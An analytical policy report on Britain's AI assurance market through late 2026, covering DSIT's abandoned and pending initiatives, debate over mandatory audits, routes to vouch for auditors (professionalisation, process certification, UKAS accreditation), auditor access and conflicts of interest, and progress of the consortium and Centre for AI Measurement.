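DSIT announced two other projects in November 2024. The AI Assurance Platform was to be a single website for guidance, tools and services, and would host new resources, starting with AIME. The Terminology Tool would explain how different countries and industries use terms such as "assurance" and "risk management". DSIT had begun work on it with NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and hoped it would help British firms sell to American customers.

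DSIT gave no launch date for either, and it is unclear whether the department finished them. The platform lost its first new resource when DSIT dropped AIME. The 2026 response directs businesses to other sources of help, including the government-supported Bridge AI programme and proposed "AI Adoption Hubs", but does not mention the platform.

Neither project was likely to change demand much. When DG Cities asked about barriers to understanding the language of assurance, 31% of respondents chose a lack of international standard terms, the most common answer. A dictionary might help some of them, but it would not help a company that understands the terms and sees no reason to buy assurance.

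### Whether to make assurance compulsory

According to DSIT's 2024 report, the government confirmed in that year's King's Speech that it intended to place binding requirements on the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI systems. These rules would have strengthened the role of AISI, the government's own evaluator, and left other uses of AI to existing regulators. Even if Parliament had passed them, they would have created little work for private firms that audit hiring tools or lending models.

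By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. On 30 November Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The government now wants international agreement before a dedicated British law and plans to seek that agreement through its 2027 G20 presidency, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported.

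Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further in a BBC interview on 6 December, rejecting calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that the United States and China dominate the development of these models, and that if Britain alone passed such a law, its access to them could be restricted. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, also reported the warning that Britain could lose access to the newest models.

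The argument has some force for advanced models, since an American developer could decide that the British market is not worth the trouble of a separate test. It is much weaker for most of what the assurance market is meant to cover. Parliament could require British employers to have their hiring tools audited for bias without asking anything of a developer in California, because an auditor can test such a tool on past applications without seeing inside the model. Even a single city, New York, has a law of this kind.

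The main argument for a duty is that voluntary demand is weakest where the harm falls on people outside the transaction. Suppose a bias audit costs an employer £20,000. It would save the employer £5,000 in expected damage to its reputation and rejected applicants £50,000 in lost earnings. The audit is worth £35,000 more than it costs, but the employer would lose £15,000 by buying it. Frontier identified this problem of externalities, and better information does not solve it. Customers don't press companies to buy assurance either. DSIT found that the public worries about a limited range of risks, so their purchases don't clearly show companies which risks matter.

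Voluntary assurance also attracts mainly companies that expect their systems to pass, because they can advertise the result. Companies that suspect a problem have a reason to avoid an audit, but a legal duty would cover them too.

There are two serious arguments against a general duty. Small firms were worried about the cost of AIME, which is a questionnaire, and an audit would be much more expensive. DSIT also says the technical standards that auditors would apply are still in development, and companies that must buy an audit with no agreed content have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest. A narrower duty, limited to uses such as recruitment or lending where a hidden fault can do serious harm, would avoid much of the expense to small firms, but it would still come before the standards are ready.

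The government could also raise demand by enforcing existing laws. Equality law applies to employers' decisions whether or not they use software to make them. If employers in the example expected to pay the £50,000 themselves, a £20,000 audit would be worth buying, and Parliament would not have to require one. But rejected applicants seldom know that a tool treated them unfairly, so a regulator would have to look for such cases itself or demand evidence from employers.

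## How can buyers know that an AI auditor is competent and independent?

For most kinds of AI audit, buyers have no reliable way to tell whether an auditor is competent and independent. DSIT admitted in its 2025 roadmap that the quality of the assurance being sold is unclear. Some organisations already issue certificates of skill in AI assurance, but DSIT found their quality hard to judge, and UKAS, the national accreditation body, had accredited none of the issuers.

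DSIT's only figure on poor assurance comes from a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group. DSIT says the report suggests that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. DSIT did not say how many tools the Forum examined or who made them, and governance tools include checklists and software as well as services. The figure is a reason to ask about an auditor's metrics, but it does not show that 38% of British audits are harmful.

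DSIT also reported that the public cares as much about which organisation carries out the assurance as about the process. This is consistent with the focus group findings in its 2024 report, although focus groups are better for explaining why people hold a view than for measuring how many do.

### Three ways to vouch for an auditor

In the roadmap, DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, all of which involve assessing the people or firms that do the checking, or the methods they use. DSIT left the certification of AI products themselves out of scope.

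| Route | What the assessor examines | Who the assessor is | The benchmark | DSIT's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | An individual auditor | A professional body or accredited trainer | Standards of skill, knowledge and conduct | The UK Cyber Security Council |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | A certification body | A technical standard for that method | An auditing service from BSI, the British Standards Institution |
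| Accreditation | An organisation that tests, inspects or certifies | UKAS | International standards for competence, impartiality and consistency | UKAS's pilot for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 |

Professionalisation can mean certification, in which people develop expertise and earn a certificate, or registration, in which an industry authority assesses the skills and experience they already have. The UK Cyber Security Council has written a standard of competence and commitment for cyber security workers across the field's specialisms, which employers can use to judge candidates. If AI had a similar scheme, the supermarket in the earlier example could look up the person who would run its bias audit.

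DSIT's example of process certification only partly fits, because it is an audit that BSI sells and nobody has certified the audit's method. BSI examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets, and uses the ISO/IEC 24027 standard to measure bias consistently. DSIT said that someone could develop a certificate against the standard in future, which auditors could then use to show that their work is consistent and repeatable.

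UKAS accredits a certification body after checking it, partly by sending assessors to watch it at work. The certification body then checks whether a company's management of AI meets ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS therefore vouches for the certifier, not for the company's AI. As with AIME, a company can have good management processes and still use a biased tool. Accreditation to certify management systems also does not show that a certifier can run a bias audit, which takes different skills.

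### Why DSIT began with people

DSIT put professionalisation first because it judged the market too immature to get the full benefit of process certification or accreditation. It argued that it is hard to say what a process certificate would cover, because assurance firms combine methods differently for each client. A certificate also fixes a method in place while best practice is changing, and may imply a consensus that does not exist. DSIT was also concerned about cost. It cited a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the expense. Its main objection to accreditation was that too few suitable standards existed.

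The shortage of standards also makes professionalisation harder. An examiner cannot judge whether someone is competent at bias audits without some agreement on what a competent bias audit involves. DSIT partly conceded this. It thought that setting up a regulated industry body immediately might be premature, and wanted a consortium to prepare the "building blocks" first. It still gave priority to professionalisation, even though that route needed the most preparation.

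When DSIT's roadmap came out in September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to completing UKAS's accreditation pilot and 12 more were working on their applications. On 17 November, BSI (2025) announced that it had become the first to gain the accreditation. DSIT knew about the pilot and wrote that accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible way to improve assurance firms in the near term, but it considered the scope of such efforts limited. BSI's new accreditation does cover only the certification of management systems.

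Certifiers also seem to see a market for checks on products. In October 2026 BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks (Singal, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, 2026). This weakens the claim that the field is too young for anything except training people. But a company can launch a scheme before experts agree on the criteria, so the launch alone does not show that the standards have matured.

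The best argument for starting with people is that they can adapt. An auditor who learned to test credit-scoring models can retrain to test chatbots, but a certificate for one method of testing credit models would be no help with chatbots. This is a good reason to prefer people to processes, but a weaker reason to prefer them to accredited firms, because accreditation examines whether an organisation is competent and impartial, and a competent organisation can also change its methods.

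DSIT's evidence of demand for professionalisation was weak. It pointed to BCS's call for AI assurance professionals to be registered and to certificates developed by the Alliance for Data Science Professionals, but neither shows that customers want registered auditors. In its own policy recommendations, BCS goes further and says the UK should require AI practitioners to register, ideally with chartered status. BCS sells AI training certificates, so it has a commercial interest in the route that the government chose and then asked BCS to lead.

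### What a competent auditor needs to know

DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to find out what skills AI auditors need. The roadmap summarises the findings but not the method, so it is hard to tell how many auditors they reflect.

The researchers found that all auditors need to understand law, ethics, the sector they work in, and risks and how to reduce them. They must also be able to judge both a system's technical compliance and its wider effects on society. People who audit an organisation's governance rely more on leadership and strategy skills, while those who assess the technology need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. If both are called "AI auditors", a buyer could mistakenly hire a governance specialist to test a model.

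Assurance firms mostly train their auditors in-house, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. Courses in cyber security, data science and internal audit teach some of the skills, but there is no clear way into the job. In-house training may be excellent, but buyers cannot easily compare one firm's with another's.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States, draws on interviews with 15 professionals and experts in auditing, model evaluation, technical standards and training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each is needed and who should certify these professionals. Some wanted technical standards because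 they bring consistency, while others had found that standards narrow what an assessor looks at.

Fifteen interviews can show that a disagreement exists, but they are too few to show how common it is. Some of the interviewees also sell assurance or training. Even so, they warned that certification might not make practice in their own trade consistent enough to improve it.

Because AI auditing requires a range of skills, the paper recommends certifying people in separate "tracks", with a common core and specialisms. An auditor could qualify to assess AI in finance without claiming to understand social media. The paper likewise asks standards bodies for both general standards and ones tailored to particular systems and uses, and asks policymakers to include the relevant skills in national training programmes. It also recommends that the industry develop a strong ethical culture and show clients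 how assurance serves their business as well as public accountability.

Another recommendation is to encourage organisations that use AI to rely on assurance, possibly through procurement. DSIT's most concrete plan of that kind ended when it withdrew AIME. Without it, an auditor may spend time and money on a qualification that few customers ask for.

### What an auditor needs to see

Even a skilled auditor can do little without access to the system. DSIT listed what an assessor may need:

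- the requirements that set the limits of what the system is for
- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs
- the algorithm that generates the model, and the model's parameters
- records of how the company monitors, updates and repairs the system
- documents on how the company manages and governs it

Few jobs need everything on the list. A reviewer of governance may need only documents. The bias audit in the supermarket example needs 10,000 applications and the tool's decision on each, but not the model itself. If the supermarket then wants to know why the tool's decisions favour men, the auditor may need the training data and "white box" access to the model's inner workings. Two reports called "AI audit" can rest on very different evidence, so a buyer should ask what the auditor was able to see.

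Trade secrets are only one reason companies withhold information. Companies may also put commercial deadlines first, or not realise that their system poses a risk. Some worry that they will hand over more than the auditor needs and expose the system to attack. Others have never kept the records an auditor asks for.

DSIT considered three remedies. The first is the "secure enclave", a protected computing environment in which an outsider can evaluate a model without taking a copy of the model or its data. AISI, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted this approach. The second is transparency standards. DSIT's example was IEEE 7001:2021, which it described as requiring all government-funded AI systems to meet transparency standards, although a technical standard is binding only when a law or contract adopts it. The third is government-backed guidelines on what clients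 and auditors should expect to share.

DSIT chose to work towards guidelines, starting with a map of what each kind of assurance requires. Guidelines should help where a client is willing but disorganised, or afraid of sharing too much. They will help less where a company has something to hide, because it can ignore them. DSIT said the government would explore ways to put the guidelines into practice, but did not name any. For now, a customer with enough bargaining power can require auditor access in its contract.

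Government evaluators have the same difficulty, because AISI cannot legally compel developers to share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A small British audit firm has much less influence over a large American developer than AISI does.

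### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Suppose an audit firm earns £100,000 a year from the company that makes the hiring tool. If it fails the tool, the company may hire a more lenient auditor next year. The auditor can avoid this without falsifying anything, by suggesting a pass mark of 75% instead of 90% or leaving the most awkward question out of the contract. A certificate of technical skill doesn't remove this pressure, and a skilled auditor may be better at finding a test that the client will pass.

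Much of what the UK calls third-party assurance has this problem. Groves and colleagues define "third-party" more strictly than DSIT does. They call an auditor second-party if it has a contract with the company under review, and reserve "third-party" for reviewers without one, such as those a government appoints. They acknowledge that the distinction is often unclear in practice. By their definition, the audit firm in the example would be second-party even if it shared no owners or staff with its client.

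Professional registration is the best reply, because it gives the individual auditor something to lose. Losing her registration could end her career, which would matter more to her than the £100,000 her employer might lose with a client. If customers will accept only reports signed by registered auditors, her employer also has a reason not to press her too hard. Law and dentistry work on this principle, and they also allow the client to pay.

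But practitioners in those professions must meet set standards to work. The planned code for AI assurance is voluntary, so an auditor who broke it could carry on selling audits. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* outlines a code that covers independence and accountability, with a professional register as a likely way for members to show that they follow it. Expulsion from the register would hurt an auditor only if customers insisted on registered auditors, and someone would first have to discover that an audit was too lenient. The outline does not mention inspections of finished audits or a disciplinary procedure, and without them registration would be a weak protection against conflicts of interest.

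Accreditation addresses impartiality more directly, because UKAS examines the firm, where the commercial pressure arises. The pressure remains, though, because companies usually choose and pay accredited certifiers too. A more direct solution would be for the supermarket to choose the auditor and require the software company to pay. The auditor would then want to please the supermarket, which has more reason to want an accurate answer. But a software company with 50 customers might face 50 audits, unless the customers agreed to share one.

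Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a bigger role for the state. They suggest Inspect, AISI's free framework, as the common testing tool. Several other countries' institutes already use it. They also want UKAS to certify firms that meet requirements AISI has helped to set for sensitive areas such as critical national infrastructure, where they think the government will need British assessors. Certification would give government buyers a list of potential suppliers and give the firms a mark of quality to show private customers.

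This would stop the companies under review from setting the criteria and give audit firms a reason to seek approval. It suits government purchases best, because the government, as the customer, appoints the auditor. If an AI developer could still choose and pay an auditor from the list, the listed firms would compete for the developer's business, and the conflict of interest would remain. AISI's experience is also mainly with advanced models and security, so it is unlikely to be an authority on AI used in hiring or lending.

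### What the government and its partners have delivered

The roadmap's main product so far is the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which started work in June 2026, nine months after DSIT announced it. BCS leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan chairs it. The other core members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith. techUK runs an advisory group for industry. Several members sell or accredit assurance. None of the core members represents customers or people affected by AI systems, although the Ada Lovelace Institute works in the public interest.

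According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium has an initial term of one year. By about June 2027, it is due to produce a code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework and a statement of what information auditors need. It is also due to make recommendations on data standards, compatibility with other countries' rules and the future of the profession. A certification scheme could launch only after that, and techUK expects it to begin with AI auditing.

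| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consortium | Running since June 2026 |
| Code of ethics, skills framework and map of information needs | Under way, with no sign of a finished version |
| Professional certification or register | Not yet in place |
| UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | Pilot finished, with at least three bodies accredited |
| Centre for AI Measurement | Under contract until March 2030 and choosing its first problems |
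| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | Most of the money appears to be committed to the centre, and there is no sign of an open call for applications |

The consortium's three main products were still in progress in September, when techUK's *One year on* (2026) invited practitioners to a meeting to test them.

UKAS has made the most progress. Its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* records that the pilot has ended and that UKAS now handles applications as part of its normal operations. Besides BSI, ISOQAR had gained accreditation by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has announced its own. A buyer who wants a supplier with well-managed AI can now look for a certificate from one of these bodies, but there is still no equivalent for a buyer who wants a bias audit.

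The Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the UK's national institute for measurement science, could eventually help buyers judge an auditor's competence. It will develop ways to define what a test measures and how uncertain the result is. If two auditors give the same hiring tool different scores, such methods could show whether one of them made a mistake or whether the gap is within the margin of error. The work is at an early stage. NPL invited evidence until 9 October on which problems to tackle first (Crick, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, 2026) and scheduled the centre's official launch for 10 November. The government speaker on the launch programme came from the new business department (NPL, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*), a hint that responsibility for assurance policy may be moving there.

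The centre also appears to have received most of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund. DSIT promised £11 million through the fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. But in January 2026 a procurement notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), announced a four-year contract for NPL worth £10.5 million before VAT. DSIT awarded it without a competition, saying that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes out of that fund, only about £500,000 is left for anyone else.

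In September, several months after the planned date, techUK still referred to the fund "as it opens for applications". NPL's launch programme mentions "future funding and support opportunities", so the centre may pass some of its money on to firms. Paying a national laboratory to develop common measurements is a defensible use of the fund, since no single audit firm could keep all the benefit of such work. But small assurance companies that expected to compete for £11 million in grants may find that they can apply for very little of it.
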